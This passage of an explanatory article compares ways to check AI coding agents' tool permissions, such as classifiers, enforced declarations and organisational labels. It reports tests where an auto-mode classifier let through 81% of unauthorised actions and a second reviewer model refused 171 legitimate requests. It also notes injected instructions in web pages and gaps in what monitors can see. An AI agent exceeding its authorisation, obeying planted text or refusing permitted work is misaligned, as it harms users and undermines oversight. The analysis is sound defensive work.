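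Independent tests give worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises one that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which targets the agent was allowed to touch were next to ones it wasn't. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones. Some unauthorised actions got through without reaching the classifier, but it also missed 70% of those it checked. The test used an earlier version of auto mode, and ordinary work probably contains far fewer tasks this ambiguous.

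The underlying difficulty is that the same call can be right or wrong depending on who authorised it. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 40 operations, such as a refund, each in two situations where it was allowed and two where it wasn't. Two of the eight models and guardrails they tried judged all 160 cases correctly. Another approved 72 of the 80 forbidden requests because its designers built it to detect harmful content rather than missing permission.

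On a harder set of 1,215 access requests, the best model made one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. When Jing and colleagues required a second model to agree, it blocked the wrong approval but also refused 171 legitimate requests that the first had approved. Adding reviewers can therefore bring back the excessive caution of a central authority.

The judge's decisions also depend on what it can read. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not what the tools return. This keeps instructions planted in a web page away from the classifier, but the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up a file's name or made it up. The Codex reviewer reads shortened tool results and can look things up, which can expose it to planted text.

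Neither design shows the judge what happens inside a tool after the call. A classifier is therefore a poor defence against a tool that does something the agent didn't ask for, though it can catch an agent that acts outside the user's request.

### Labels from the organisation that deploys the agent

The organisation that runs the agent can also write its own labels. It has a better incentive than either the builder or a central authority, because it has to deal with both the interruptions and the accidents. It also knows how valuable its data is, so it could let `merge_notes` run without approval on lunch menus but require approval for contracts.

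Waghmare and Sufi's system lets the deploying organisation raise or lower a tool's class if it records a reason, though the organisation can't lower the class of a disclosure. The system can also make some tools restorable by saving the old state before each call. If the backup fails, the system applies the stricter class.

However, backups don't replace the user's attention. In the replay, 15 of 59 file additions qualified for a backup instead of an approval request. One was in the ordinary runs, and 14 were in runs containing planted instructions. The user could have recovered the files but would have lost 14 chances to notice that something was wrong.

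Commercial products let companies set rules of this kind for destinations and actions. With Claude Code, a company can list the websites, code repositories and cloud storage it trusts, and add prohibitions that its employees can't override by asking the agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lets a company customise the policy that the reviewing model applies.

The company usually knows its own data much better than it knows the builder's code. If its staff just copy `readOnlyHint` into an internal list, they are still relying on the builder's claim. Checking 20 servers at four hours each would take one person two weeks, and some of the work would need repeating after updates. A large company can spare the staff time. Someone who installs a notes server at home is also deploying an agent, but is unlikely to spend four hours checking the server.

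### What would have happened to `search_notes`?

The version that sends each query to an outside service is still labelled read-only and closed-domain. Whether the substitutes for trusting that label work here depends heavily on where the server runs.

| Substitute | As a local program | As a remote service | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced declaration | Stops the leak if the declaration leaves out network access | Can't limit the operator's computer | The builder, and users who answer permission requests |
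| Outside registry | Warns users if someone has examined this version | Depends on what the operator discloses | The registry's maintainers |
| Test run | Finds the leak if it happens during the test | Can't show where the operator forwards a query | Whoever runs the tests |
| Per-call check | Probably approves an ordinary search | Can stop a confidential query before it leaves | The host's developer or the user, on every call |
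| Deploying organisation's label | Can require a container without network access | Can ban confidential queries to this operator | The organisation |

For the local program, the enforced limit is the best of these because it doesn't depend on the builder's honesty. The limit is weaker when the server has a legitimate reason to go online. If the user allows a connection so that `search_notes` can sync saved searches between devices, the company that runs the sync service can receive every query without the container blocking it.

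For the remote service, only the measures in the last two rows can control what the operator receives, because they apply before the query leaves the user's computer. A classifier with default settings may still approve the query, since the user asked for a search. To block it, the classifier would need an explicit rule, such as one against naming a merger target in queries to this operator. A company that can't accept the remaining risk could ask the operator for a copy of the server to run on its own machines, where a container can block network access.
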